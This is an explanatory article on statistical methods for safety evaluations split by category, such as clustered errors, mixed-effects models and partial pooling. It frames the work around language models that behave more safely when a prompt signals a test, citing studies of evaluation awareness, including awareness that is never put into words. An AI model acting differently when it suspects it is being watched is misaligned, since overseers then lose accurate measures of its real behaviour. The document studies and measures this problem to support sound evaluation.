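# Analysing safety test results split by category: mixed-effects models, clustered errors, multiple tests and Simpson's paradox

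## Safety results split by category, and the gap that test awareness might explain

In a safety evaluation, testers put a language model in situations where it could do something harmful and count how often it does. *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk* (2026) describes counting harmful outputs as a standard way to evaluate a model's safety. Testers often split the count by type of behaviour, such as fraud, privacy or weapons, because an overall figure can hide the fact that a model rarely does harm in fraud tests but often does in privacy tests.

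Some models can tell tests from ordinary use better than chance, and if a model behaves well mainly when tested, its score would overstate how safe it is in ordinary use. Testers have therefore begun to run each prompt in two versions, one that looks like real use and one that contains some sign of a test, and to tabulate the difference in unsafe rates for each category.

Analysts disagree about how to read such a table. Some report one average with suitably wide error bars, and some fit a regression in which the effect can vary by category. Others test each category separately, or insist on deciding the mix of categories before averaging. They can reach different conclusions from the same numbers, partly because they are answering different questions.

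### Items, categories and test cues

An *item* is one test scenario or prompt, which testers may run several times and under several conditions. A *category* is a labelled group of items that test the same kind of behaviour.

Researchers choose which categories to split results by. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built scenarios in which a model working as a research assistant could sabotage safety research. Each scenario specifies a research goal, a research activity, whether the work might replace the model under test, and whether the model works alone or with a user. The team reported results for five sets of scenarios. Two of the models often refused to help, depending mostly on the research goal. Removing the threat of replacement made no difference to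 the aggregate refusal rate. Splitting the same runs by goal would therefore show a strong contrast between categories, while splitting them by threat would show almost none.

A *test cue* is anything in the prompt that suggests the model is being evaluated. In *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, Garg, Mitra and colleagues (2026) varied only the cue. They used 199 harmful and 200 harmless requests, in English and five Indian languages, and put one of five short openings before each. The plainest opening had no note, the strongest stated that the conversation was a formal AI safety evaluation, and a milder one mentioned only that an AI safety team reviews the logs. Four models answered every request under every opening. The wording of each request stayed the same, so a difference between two answers to it comes from the note.

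Another language model, the judge, usually then labels each run safe or unsafe. Garg and colleagues hid the cue from their judge. This matters a good deal because a judge that can see the words "safety evaluation" might grade more leniently. They also compared its labels with those of native speakers using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. Kappa was at least 0.85 in four of the Indian languages and only 0.56 in Telugu, where four prompts accounted for 46 of the 68 disagreements.

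Judges' reliability can also vary by category, and testers rarely have enough human labels to measure this. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), a benchmark split by behaviour, checks its judges on 14 to 32 human-labelled items per behaviour. For one judge on hallucination, the plausible range for kappa is 0.44 to 0.90. Some of the variation between categories in a safety table may therefore come from the judge.

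### The gap and its sign

The *gap* is the unsafe rate under the deployment-like prompt minus the unsafe rate under the prompt with a test cue, in percentage points. A positive gap means the model behaves worse when nothing in the prompt suggests a test, so the test makes it look safer than it is. The gap is negative if the model behaves worse with the cue.

Garg and colleagues found that the explicit test cue raised refusal of harmful requests by 13.8 points on average, with an increase in all 24 combinations of model and language. This is a gap of +13.8 if every answer other than a refusal counts as unsafe. Milder cues had smaller effects. Mentioning review by a safety team raised refusal by 7.1 points, and mentioning logging for service quality, with no hint of evaluation, raised it by 2.5. A model's gap therefore depends on which two prompts are compared.

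Reports should give the sign of the gap as well as its size, because the gap can be negative. In *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, Burnat and Davidson (2026) presented the same 20 items as part of an internal safety evaluation, as a message from a live user, and as a plain request. OLMo-3-Instruct gave harmful help in 7.1% of runs under the live-user version and 3.6% under the evaluation version, a small positive gap. For Llama-3.1-8B the gap was −17.5 points, meaning it gave harmful help more often under the evaluation version. These pilot results are fragile, because most of the contrast between model families disappeared when a different judge labelled the same answers, and a single item produced 29 of OLMo-3-Instruct's 48 harmful responses.

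*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) defines a "Safety Validity Gap" as an absolute difference, but recommends publishing the signed difference beside it. An absolute difference doesn't show whether a test makes the model look safer or less safe than it is. Averaging absolute differences over many categories also gives a positive number even when all the differences are due to noise.

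In their data, average compliance with harmful requests across 35 models was 18.0% for the original wording, 12.2% with a note that the situation was real, and 13.2% with a note that a grader would assess the response. Compliance was only 1 point lower with the "real" note than with the "graded" note, but each note lowered it by about 5 or 6 points from the original. Adding a note that the situation is real, to make a prompt resemble deployment, is itself an intervention, and an analyst who compares that prompt only with the test version will miss its effect.

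### Three claims that a gap can seem to support

People often go from a positive gap to the conclusion that the model "knew it was being tested and behaved itself". That sentence contains three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The test cue changes the model's behaviour.
- The model recognises the test.
- Recognising the test causes the change in behaviour.

The paired comparison tests whether the cue changes behaviour, but not why. Burnat and Davidson list three mechanisms that could explain the gap: ordinary sensitivity to wording, familiarity with benchmark material from training, and a response to the cue as a sign of evaluation. They also concede that their cue, "internal safety evaluation", both signals a test and reminds the model of safety. The reminder alone may cause part of the gap. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), an evaluation of AI agents, explicit safety warnings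 lowered unsafe behaviour for most models, noticeably in categories such as autonomy and much less in robustness. Such a warning could produce a gap that varies by category even if the model never considered whether it was being tested.

Whether a model recognised a test has to be measured separately. *Measured awareness* is an indicator that the model took a run for a test, based on its written reasoning, its answers or its internal activations. Souly and colleagues searched transcripts for unprompted mentions of testing. With reasoning switched on, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the possibility in 17.1% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 36.3%. GPT-5 never did, but the testers had no access to its reasoning, so the zero is weak evidence about what the model recognised.

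They also asked models directly whether a transcript came from an evaluation. On everyday coding tasks, most models could not reliably tell the institute's simulation from real usage logs. Models did better on the sabotage scenarios, often citing the high stakes. The task itself can therefore reveal that it is a test, even in a realistic setting, and models may be more aware of being tested in categories built around dramatic situations than in mundane ones.

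The indicators of test awareness do not agree well. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) studied six open-weight models and used each model's internal activations to score how test-like a prompt was. At the best layer, this score separated test prompts from real conversations clearly better than chance. The models' written output contained no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of cases. Across prompts, the correlation between the internal score and the written signs was below 0.19 in every model. An analyst who labels runs "aware" from written reasoning would therefore pick out quite different runs from one who uses activations.

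The prompt also doesn't settle whether the model thinks it is being tested, so models usually have some suspicion of a test even in the deployment-like half of a comparison. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described real deployment still indicated, with a probability of 15% to 55%, that they were in an evaluation.

Even when there is a gap and good evidence that a model recognised the test, recognition may not have caused the gap, since a model can notice a test and act as it would have anyway. For this reason, Nayan and colleagues separate behaviour, internal representation and causal role. Among six of their measures, only 1 of 15 pairwise correlations across models was significant. The absence of stated awareness is equally hard to interpret. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya,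 Haskins and Adams studied coding models trained to use Python type hints, a harmless stylistic marker, more often in evaluation-like settings. After they resampled one model's reasoning until no mention of evaluation was detected, a 7-point difference in type hints remained. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports conflicting results from experiments that insert or remove such mentions. Showing that awareness caused a gap requires an experiment that changes awareness itself.

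### An invented dataset

An invented evaluation makes the effect of the choice of analysis easier to see, because real evaluations differ in so many other ways. This one has 8 categories of 50 items each, and the testers ran each of the 400 items once with a deployment-like prompt and once with a prompt containing a test cue.

| Category | Unsafe only under the deployment-like prompt | Unsafe only under the test cue | Gap (points) |
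|---|---|---|---|
| Lying to the user | 12 | 2 | +20 |
| Hiding errors | 11 | 3 | +16 |
| Leaking data | 10 | 4 | +12 |
| Fraud | 7 | 5 | +4 |
| Harassment | 6 | 5 | +2 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Privacy | 5 | 6 | −2 |
| Weapons | 5 | 7 | −4 |
| All | 62 | 38 | +6 |

For lying to the user, the gap is (12 − 2) / 50, or +20 points. Overall, it is (62 − 38) / 400, or +6 points. The other 300 items got the same verdict under both prompts. The gap is the same whether those verdicts were safe or unsafe, because an item that is unsafe both times adds equally to both rates.

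The surplus of 24 items comes entirely from lying, hiding errors and leaking data; the differences in the other five categories sum to zero. The pattern is hard to interpret because each category has only 50 items, so a few different verdicts would change it. The table also includes no measure of test awareness, so by itself it is evidence only about whether the cue changes behaviour.

### The simplest paired analysis

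Each item scores +1 if it was unsafe only under the deployment-like prompt, −1 if it was unsafe only under the test cue, and 0 if the verdict did not change. The average score is 0.06, which equals the 6-point gap.

How far could this figure be off by luck? Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in an evaluation as a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of possible questions. The *standard error* is then the typical distance between an estimate from one such draw and the true average in the population. For paired results Miller computes it from the differences within items:

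SE = √[ Σ(dᵢ − d̄)² / (n − 1) / n ]

Here dᵢ is the score of item i, d̄ is the average score and n is the number of items. The squared deviations add up to 98.56. Dividing this sum by 399 and then by 400, and taking the square root, gives 0.025, or 2.5 points.

A *95% confidence interval* extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, here from 1.1 to 10.9 points. If testers repeated the exercise many times with new items, and the assumptions held, about 95% of the intervals they computed would contain the true gap. The interval excludes zero, but it is too wide to show whether the gap is close to 11 points, which would matter to most readers of a safety report, or close to 1 point, which would hardly matter to them.

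The *p-value* is the probability of a result at least as far from zero as the observed one if the true gap were zero. With no true gap, each of the 100 items that changed verdict would be equally likely to go either way. A split at least as uneven as 62 to 38, in either direction, would then occur about 2% of the time, so the p-value is about 0.02. By convention, many researchers call a result "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value is not the probability that the cue has no effect, and it does not measure the size of the effect.

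Pairing the scores by item makes the estimated difference between prompts more precise. A model that misbehaves on an item under one prompt tends to misbehave on it under the other, and subtracting one score from the other for each item removes this shared variation from the noise. By Miller's formula, if the two sets of scores have equal variance and a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference (the square of its standard error).

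An analyst who prefers one average with clustered error bars would accept the 6-point gap but not the error bar of 2.5, because results for items in the same category may be correlated and the error bar should allow for that. One who fits a mixed-effects model, a regression with fixed coefficients and random effects for groups such as items and categories, would also estimate how much the gap varies between categories. Someone who tests each category separately would object that a 6-point gap fits neither lying to the user nor weapons, and would run eight tests with a correction for the extra chances of a false alarm. An analyst who fixes the mix of categories first would accept the comparison between prompts, since both cover the same items, but would ask why each category should count for an eighth of the total.

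## The case for one average with clustered error bars

Some analysts favour a single average because it needs no model of the data. Anyone with the spreadsheet can recompute the 6-point average gap in the invented evaluation, and that gap means the same thing whether the category gaps follow a bell curve or fall into two clumps. If the testers name the average in advance as their main result, they have only one test to run and can't pick a convenient category for the headline afterwards.

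These analysts would change only the error bar of 2.5 points, which treats the 400 items as independent. A *clustered standard error* allows results within a group to be correlated in any pattern and assumes only that the groups are independent of each other. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) compares this approach with a regression with a random intercept, which gives each group its own deviation in baseline. If results are equally correlated within every group, both methods give the same estimate of how much the grouping adds to the variance. If some groups contain near-duplicates and others don't, the clustered formula still estimates the right variance from the data, whereas the regression uses one pooled figure for every group.

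### From single items to groups of items

Miller's framework supplies the formulas. After the random draw of items and the paired differences, its next step splits an item's score into the average it would reach over endless runs and the luck of a particular run. With K runs per item, the variance of the overall average is

Var = [ Var(x) + E(σ²) / K ] / n

Here x is an item's long-run average, σ² is the variance of single runs of that item, E denotes an average over items, and n is the number of items. Adding items shrinks both parts of the variance, while adding runs per item shrinks only the part due to chance variation between runs. In Miller's example, each answer is right or wrong and x is spread evenly from 0 to 1. Running every item twice then cuts the total variance by a third, and running it four times cuts it by half, but more runs can never cut it by more than two thirds. In a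 paired comparison on 198 questions, running each question ten times instead of once lowers the smallest difference detectable 80% of the time from 13.2 to 7.5 points.

The testers in the invented example ran each item once per prompt, so some of the 100 items that changed verdict may have done so by chance. Repeated runs would reduce this noise. Miller warns against reducing it by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In one of his examples, this removes the random variation in the answers but triples the variance between items. In another, it moves the average score from 2/3 to 3/4.

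An analyst with several runs per item has to average each item's runs before computing the standard error. With ten runs of each of 400 items, the sample size is 400, and treating the runs as 4,000 independent results would make the error bar too small. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites the ecologist Hurlbert's name for this mistake, "sacrificial pseudoreplication".

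When the items themselves come in related groups, Miller uses the clustered formula. For paired differences it amounts to

SE = (1/n) × √[ Σ_c ( Σ_i (d_ic − d̄) )² ]

where d_ic is the score of item i in group c and d̄ is the overall average. The analyst subtracts the overall average from each score, adds up these deviations within each group, squares the group totals and sums them. If items in a group deviate independently, most of the deviations cancel before the squaring. If they lean the same way, the group total is large and so is the standard error. With perfect correlation inside groups, each group counts as a single observation.

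Miller applied the single-score version of this method to results from Anthropic's models on three public evaluations. In DROP and RACE-H, several questions share a reading passage, and MGSM consists of maths problems translated into several languages.

| Evaluation | Questions | Groups | Clustered error (points) | Naive error (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 1.34 | 0.44 | 3.05 |
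| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 1.62 | 0.86 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 1.10 |

The naive standard error treats all questions as independent. For DROP, it produces a confidence interval a third as wide as it should be. The average over DROP's 9,622 questions has about the same variance as an average over 1,000 independent ones. For RACE-H, clustering the errors makes hardly any difference.

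### Why a very small correlation can matter

The *design effect*, a standard quantity in survey sampling, is the factor by which grouping raises the variance of an average. For groups of m items it is

1 + (m − 1) r

where r is the correlation between two items from the same group. Working backwards from Miller's ratios gives an r of about 0.5 for DROP, 0.3 for MGSM and 0.1 for RACE-H. These are rough values, because passages differ in how many questions they carry. DROP combines a high correlation with about 16 questions per passage, while RACE-H has a low one and about three.

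In the invented dataset r is only 0.012, but each category has 50 items, so the design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.012, or about 1.6. The variance of the average rises by about 60%, and the 400 items carry as much information as about 250 independent ones. This happens because averaging the 50 items in a category reduces their independent noise but not the small deviation they share.

The r in this calculation is the correlation between differences in paired scores, so it rises only if the gap between the two prompts varies across categories. Weapons items could have a far lower unsafe rate than privacy items under both prompts without raising r.

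The design effect also limits how much adding items can help. If the testers kept their eight categories, the standard error would fall from about 3.1 points to no lower than about 1.9, however many items they added. By Miller's planning formula, they would need a standard error of about 1.1 to detect a true gap of 3 points 80% of the time. Adding items to these eight categories could not achieve that, though adding categories might.

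In *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, Qiu (2026) tested how well the formula predicts the noise in real evaluations by estimating r on one part of the data and checking the prediction on another. One test used GSM-Symbolic, a set of school maths problems in which each template has many variants. Across repeated draws of 100 problems, one model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The naive interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, so its *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true score, fell from 99% with 100 templates to 51% with ten.

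The within-template correlation was 0.74. The textbook design effect underpredicted the growth in the standard deviation by 13% to 21%, because it assumes an unlimited supply of templates and the benchmark has few. After correcting for this, Qiu predicted that using ten templates would give 3.49 times the standard deviation of using 100 templates, and measured 3.52. The correlation within a repository was only about 0.04 in SWE-bench Verified, a set of coding tasks from 12 software repositories. Even so, taking 20 tasks from each of two repositories gave a standard deviation 25% larger than taking 40 tasks at random.

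### Runs, paraphrases or categories

The size of the correction depends on which results the analyst treats as a group. The lowest level is repeated runs of one item, and averaging each item's runs accounts for the correlation between them. The next level is paraphrases of one scenario. Testers often build a large evaluation by rewording a small number of scenarios, and the rewordings tend to succeed or fail together, as MGSM's translations do. If the 400 invented items were 80 scenarios in five wordings each, with a correlation of 0.5 between wordings, the design effect would be 3 and the evaluation would be about as precise as one with 133 independent items. The highest level in the table is the category.

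These levels are easy to confuse. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a Python library for computing such intervals, attributes Miller's threefold ratio to repeated sampling of the same item, but Miller measured it on DROP, where different questions share a passage. Someone who followed the library's description might cluster only the runs of each item and leave out the larger source of correlation.

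When groups nest, clustering at the highest level also accounts for correlation at the levels below. An analyst who clusters by category doesn't need to adjust separately for paraphrases or runs within a category. The drawback is that this leaves few groups from which to estimate the standard error.

*GYROval* cites work by Abadie and colleagues showing that the choice to cluster depends on how researchers sampled the items and assigned the treatment, so correlation within groups is not enough to justify it. In the invented evaluation, every item received both prompts, so the assignment gives no reason to cluster by category. The sampling gives a reason only if the eight categories represent a longer list. Qiu found that sampling mattered in MATH-500, a set of maths problems. When each draw took all its problems from a few combinations of subject and difficulty, the design effect seemed to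 account for the extra noise. The extra noise disappeared when every draw had the same mix.

### Eight categories are few

Suppose the analyst does cluster by category. The "lying to the user" category has a surplus of 10 items, and 50 items at the overall average would have a surplus of 3, so its group total is the difference, +7. The eight group totals, in the order of the table, are 7, 5, 3, −1, −2, −3, −4 and −5. Their squares sum to 138. The square root of 138 is 11.75, and dividing that by 400 gives a standard error of 2.94 points. The 95% interval runs from 0.2 to 11.8 points and just excludes zero.

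This interval is too narrow. The formula measures the categories' spread around their own average, which is always smaller than their spread around the unknown true average. The usual small-sample correction multiplies the variance by 8/7, which raises the standard error to 3.14 points. The multiplier of 1.96 is also too small, because it is right only if the standard error is known precisely, and this one is estimated from eight numbers. The *t distribution* allows for that uncertainty with thicker tails than the normal curve. With 7 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of categories, the multiplier is 2.36. With both corrections, the interval is −1.4 to 13.4, which includes zero.

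The average gap is 6 points in all three analyses, but the p-value rises from about 0.02 with independent items to 0.04 with the plain clustered formula and 0.10 with the correction. With categories of equal size, the corrected analysis is the same as computing an ordinary standard error from eight data points, one gap per category, so the wide interval isn't surprising.

The standard guide to this problem is by the econometricians Colin Cameron and Douglas Miller (2015), who is not the Miller of the evaluation formulas. *GYROval* reports their warning that clustered errors are too small when there are few groups, and that they put the usual minimum at about 50. It adds that with 11 to 20 groups, tests meant to give false alarms 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time. The minimum of 50 is a rule of thumb, and the bias also depends on how unequal the groups are.

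Qiu's results show how quickly coverage falls as the number of groups shrinks. He computed 95% intervals with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole groups from the data and is closely related to the clustered formula. On SWE-bench Verified, coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 82% with four and 53% with two. With one repository it was zero, because resampling a single group always returns the same data.

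### Remedies

The correction that gave 3.14 points is the simplest remedy. *Bias-reduced* errors, the best known of which is CR2, refine it by adjusting each group's deviations for how strongly that group influences the average. They usually come with an estimate of the degrees of freedom. In the invented dataset, CR2 gives exactly the same answer, 3.14 points with 7 degrees of freedom, because all categories have 50 items. The answers would differ if fraud had 200 items and harassment had 10.

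In the *wild cluster bootstrap*, the analyst assumes that the true gap is zero and, for each category, randomly either flips the sign of all its scores or leaves them alone. Repeating this shows how large an average gap could arise from chance differences between categories. Eight categories allow only 256 patterns of flips, so the analyst can list them all. In 40 of them, the average is at least as far from zero as the observed 6 points, which gives a p-value of about 0.16. Sixteen of those 40 tie exactly with the observed result, so the test is rather coarse with so few categories. Like the t interval, it still gives only weak evidence for a gap when the categories are treated as a sample.

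Neither CR2 nor the wild bootstrap can add information about how much categories vary. Qiu suggests estimating r from earlier results on the same benchmark, then multiplying the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. On the concentrated designs, including the one with a single repository, this restored coverage to 93–98%. It did not work for pass@16, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts succeeds, where coverage was as low as 76%. A team evaluating a new model would also have to assume that the earlier estimate of r applies to that model, and Qiu found that r varies considerably between systems tested on the same tasks.

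Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) argue more broadly in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that many specialised evaluations are too small to rely on the central limit theorem (CLT). Under this theorem, averages of many independent observations roughly follow a normal curve, which justifies the multiplier of 1.96. In simulations, they drew 100 true success rates and generated 200 datasets for each, at sizes from 3 to 100 questions. With 100 questions, intervals labelled 95% contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. For questions in groups, Miller's clustered intervals also contained the true rate too rarely in small datasets.

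The failure is most obvious when the rate is near zero, as it often is in safety tests. If a model is never unsafe on 50 items, the normal formula gives a standard error of zero and an interval of no width. The *Wilson interval*, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend for a single rate, runs from 0% to about 7% in that case. For grouped questions they recommend a Bayesian analysis, which combines the data with a starting distribution for the unknown rates. It was the only method they compared that had the right coverage at every sample size.

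That comparison favours the Bayesian method somewhat, because the simulations drew the true rates from the same distributions that the method assumes. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched distributions, and Bayesian coverage was generally no lower than that of the normal approximation. Their main comparison for grouped questions includes neither CR2 nor the wild cluster bootstrap, so it doesn't show that analysts need Bayesian methods to get acceptable intervals. They answer the objection that the normal approximation is usually good enough by arguing that it is hard to know in advance how many questions are enough, and that the alternatives are as easy to use and no worse in large samples.

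In the invented dataset, I think 400 independent items are enough for a normal approximation, but the approximation is much less safe with the 50 items in each category, of which 11 to 14 changed verdict. Clustering by category leaves only eight units. The Bayesian remedy also has a drawback for people who chose a plain average to avoid modelling. It is already a form of mixed-effects model, because it assumes that each group has its own success rate, drawn from a common distribution.

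### RefusalBench and its reason for clustering

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) explain why they chose clustered errors for a large set of refusal data. Their benchmark has 47 protein-design tasks, each written in three versions whose biological targets are benign, borderline or dual-use (useful for research but open to misuse). They gave each of the 141 prompts to 19 models five times. The models' overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% to 94.6%.

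To test whether Anthropic's models refuse more than others, they fitted a logistic regression to 12,684 answers from 18 of the models. This kind of regression models the *log-odds* of refusal (the logarithm of the chance of refusing divided by the chance of not refusing). With task type and risk level held fixed, the odds of refusal were 21 times as high for Anthropic's models as for the others. Clustering the errors by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.58 to 30.34 for this ratio.

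Weidener and colleagues say that a full mixed-effects model was unnecessary because prompt identity accounts for only 2.2% of the variance in outcomes, a within-prompt correlation of 0.022. That figure does not fit the variance they report beside it. They put the variance between prompts at 0.405 on the log-odds scale. The usual convention for logistic models sets the remaining variance at π²/3, or 3.29, so the correlation should be

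0.405 / (0.405 + 3.29) ≈ 0.11

which is five times the stated value. They may have computed 0.022 on another scale, but a rough conversion to probabilities, at the overall refusal rate of about 30%, still gives more than 0.08.

The argument would be weak even if the correlation of 0.022 were right. With about 90 answers per prompt, the design effect for an average refusal rate would be about 3, or nearly 11 with a correlation of 0.11, and neither is small enough to ignore. A low correlation also isn't a reason to prefer clustered errors to a mixed-effects model, since clustered errors are meant to work whatever the correlation is. Weidener and colleagues give a better reason in the same passage: clustered errors need no assumption about the distribution of random effects.

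A low correlation within prompts also doesn't rule out a high correlation within other groups, and grouping by model matters more here. Every prompt went to every model, so a prompt that provokes refusals does so for Anthropic's models and their competitors alike, and much of its effect cancels out in the comparison. Differences between models don't cancel this way, because each model is on only one side of the comparison. Answers from the same model resemble each other, so the 12,684 answers can't be treated as independent when they come from only 18 models.

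Weidener and colleagues noticed this and re-estimated the effect with clustering by model. The odds ratio stayed at 21, but the interval widened to between 5.70 and 77.55, about three and a half times as wide on the log scale. As a check, they also fitted a mixed-effects model, in which the estimated variance was 2.70 between models and 0.85 between prompts. They call the wider interval "the honest answer to the unit-of-analysis question". I think they are right, although with only 18 models, four of them from Anthropic, it is probably still too narrow. The finding that Anthropic's models refuse more in this benchmark still holds, since the lower limit is far above 1, but the size of the effect is much less certain than the interval clustered by prompt suggests.

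The single odds ratio also combines quite different comparisons. Anthropic's models refused 43.8% of benign prompts and the others refused 12.9%, a difference of 31 percentage points. On borderline prompts the rates were 93.1% and 16.5%, a difference of 77 points. Clustered errors show the uncertainty in the average effect but don't measure this variation, which a mixed-effects model with random slopes would estimate.

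## The case for mixed-effects models of items and categories

A mixed-effects model estimates the overall gap, the gap in each category and the spread of gaps between categories in a single fit. An average with clustered errors gives only the overall gap. Supporters also like that mixed-effects models let categories *borrow strength* from each other. If a category has few items, its observed gap is mostly noise, and the gaps in other categories help estimate its true gap.

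### The equation

For the invented evaluation, the logistic form of the model is

log-odds(unsafe) = β₀ + β₁x + u_i + v_c + w_c x

where x is 1 for the deployment-like prompt and 0 for the prompt with a test cue, i is the item and c is its category. The terms are:

- β₀, the intercept: the log-odds of an unsafe run for a typical item in a typical category, with the test cue.
- β₁, the condition effect: the change in log-odds when the deployment-like prompt replaces the one with the cue.
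- u_i, the item intercept: how much more or less often item i provokes unsafe behaviour than other items in its category, under either prompt.
- v_c, the category intercept: the same kind of difference for a whole category.
- w_c, the category slope: how far the condition effect in category c departs from β₁.

The two β terms are fixed coefficients. The regression treats the u, v and w terms as draws from normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the width of each distribution. If weapons items have a low unsafe rate under both prompts, v_c accounts for it, while w_c accounts for differences between categories in the effect of the test cue, such as a larger effect for lying than for weapons. The width of the w_c distribution is the spread of that effect between categories.

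Items are *nested* in categories, because each item belongs to only one. Items and prompts are *crossed*, because every item appears with both prompts. Real evaluations often mix the two arrangements. *Talked Out of the Truth* (Islam, Okuyama and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models that reason about images give in when a user insists on a wrong answer. One check used four wordings of each of five types of pressure. Wordings were nested in types, while items were crossed with both. Items were also crossed with the five language models, but incompletely, because only 23 of the 136 items went to all five. A mixed-effects model can use such incomplete data without discarding the items that some language models were not given.

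### Partial pooling in the invented dataset

A linear version of the same model, in percentage points, makes the arithmetic easier to follow. The eight category gaps range from +20 to −4 and have a variance of 78.9. Part of this is sampling error, since a gap measured on 50 items has a standard error of about 7 points, or a variance of 48.9. The remaining 30.0 estimates the variance of the true gaps, which corresponds to a standard deviation between categories of about 5.5 points.

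The *shrinkage factor* is the share of the observed variance that reflects true differences:

30.0 / 78.9 = 0.38

*Partial pooling* keeps 38% of each category's distance from the overall average and discards the rest as probable noise. For the category "lying to the user", the estimate is 6 + 0.38 × (20 − 6), or +11.3 points.

| Category | Raw gap | Partially pooled gap |
|---|---|---|
| Lying to the user | +20 | +11.3 |
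| Hiding errors | +16 | +9.8 |
| Leaking data | +12 | +8.3 |
| Fraud | +4 | +5.2 |
| Harassment | +2 | +4.5 |
| Unsafe medical advice | 0 | +3.7 |
| Privacy | −2 | +3.0 |
| Weapons | −4 | +2.2 |

Pooling changes the estimated gap for weapons from −4 to +2.2. This is reasonable because a raw gap of −4 with a standard error of 7 is very weak evidence that the true gap is negative, and the average gap across categories is positive. If the spread really is 5.5 points, pooling also cuts the standard error for a category from about 7 points to 4.7.

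The spread is the weak point because it is estimated from only eight gaps. If the true gaps are normally distributed, a 95% interval for the spread runs from zero to about 17 points. The estimated gap for lying to the user would shrink to +7.1 with a spread of 2 points, but only to +15.4 with a spread of 10. Both spreads are well inside the interval, so the estimate of +11.3 is much less certain than reporting it to one decimal place implies.

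The overall gap is still 6 points. Its variance is the sum of the true variance and the sampling variance, divided by the number of categories:

SE = √[ (30.0 + 48.9) / 8 ] = 3.14

This equals the corrected standard error from clustering by category, so the two methods give the same headline result when every category has the same number of items. Having few categories is as much a problem here as in the clustered analysis, and the interval again needs a multiplier of 2.36.

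The methods can give different headline gaps when categories differ in size. A plain average counts every item equally, so a category with 200 items has 20 times the weight of one with 10. The mixed-effects model weights each category by how precisely its gap is estimated, allowing for true variation in the gap between categories, which here would reduce the ratio to about 6.5.

### Random intercepts alone

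Some analysts include u_i and v_c but leave out w_c. They allow categories to differ in baseline but hold the condition effect equal across categories. In the invented dataset, this brings the standard error back down to 2.5 points, the same as in the simplest paired analysis. Readers who see "mixed-effects model with random effects for category" may well wrongly assume that the interval allows for variation in the condition effect between categories.

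The error matters if readers want a conclusion about categories in general. Suppose the true gaps average zero across all possible categories, with a spread of 5.5 points. An analysis with only intercepts would give a false positive for an overall gap about 12% of the time, instead of the intended 5%.

The literature on this problem comes largely from psycholinguistics, where experimenters show the same sentences to many people and need to generalise to new people and sentences. *How Well Can Saliency Models Predict Fixation Selection in Scenes*, a paper on eye movements, summarises the dispute over which random slopes to include. Schielzeth and Forstmeier showed that leaving out slopes that vary raises the false-positive rate. Barr and colleagues (2013) recommended "maximal" models, with every random slope and correlation that the design allows. Matuschek and colleagues (2017) replied that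 if some of these effects hardly vary, a maximal model can lose a lot of power to detect real effects.

In the invented evaluation, including the category slope reduces power only modestly. Even if the gap were the same in every category, testers would need a true gap of about 8 points to detect it 80% of the time, compared with about 7 without the slope. That loss of power seems worth accepting to avoid the 12% error rate.

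With k random effects per category, the regression has to estimate k(k + 1)/2 variances and correlations, so the number grows quickly in larger designs. Two prompts need an intercept and one slope, which means three variances and correlations. Five prompts would require 15, which is too many to estimate from eight categories.

### Singular fits and priors

A model that is too complex for the data often ends in a *singular fit*, in which the software estimates a spread of exactly zero or a correlation of exactly 1 or −1. A common response is to simplify the model. *Letter and word identification in the fovea and parafovea* describes removing correlations first, then slopes for interactions, then the slopes with the smallest variance. *Sensory sharpening and semantic prediction errors unify competing models of predictive processing* keeps the largest structure that converges without a singular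 fit.

Such rules are risky with eight categories. If the true spread were 5.5 points and testers repeated the invented evaluation with new categories, the observed variance would fall below 48.9 about a quarter of the time. The estimated spread would be zero in those cases, and an analyst following the rule would drop the slope. An estimate of zero from so few categories is therefore poor evidence that the gap is the same in every category.

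Fixing the order of simplification in advance at least stops analysts from choosing the version of the model they like best. *ManyBabies 3*, a study of infant learning across many laboratories, lists seven random effects in the order in which the team would remove them, with the laboratories' slope for trial type second. A safety team could also set an order in advance, but it should leave the category slope on the test cue until near the end, because that slope measures the variation that a table split by category is meant to show.

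The other remedy is to fit a Bayesian model with a *prior*, or starting distribution, for the spread. The fit averages over all plausible spreads, including those above zero when the best single estimate is zero. *Strong Expectations Cancel Locality Effects*, a study of reading in Hindi, moved its main analysis to Bayesian software partly because the software can fit complex hierarchical models. With few categories, the prior strongly influences the result, so analysts should report how the result changes under other reasonable priors.

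### Log-odds and percentage points

The equation uses log-odds because a probability can't fall below 0% or rise above 100%. As a result, the same effect in log-odds can produce different gaps in percentage points, depending on the starting rate. Doubling the odds raises an unsafe rate from 2% to 3.9%, a gap of 1.9 points, but it raises a rate from 50% to 66.7%, a gap of 16.7 points.

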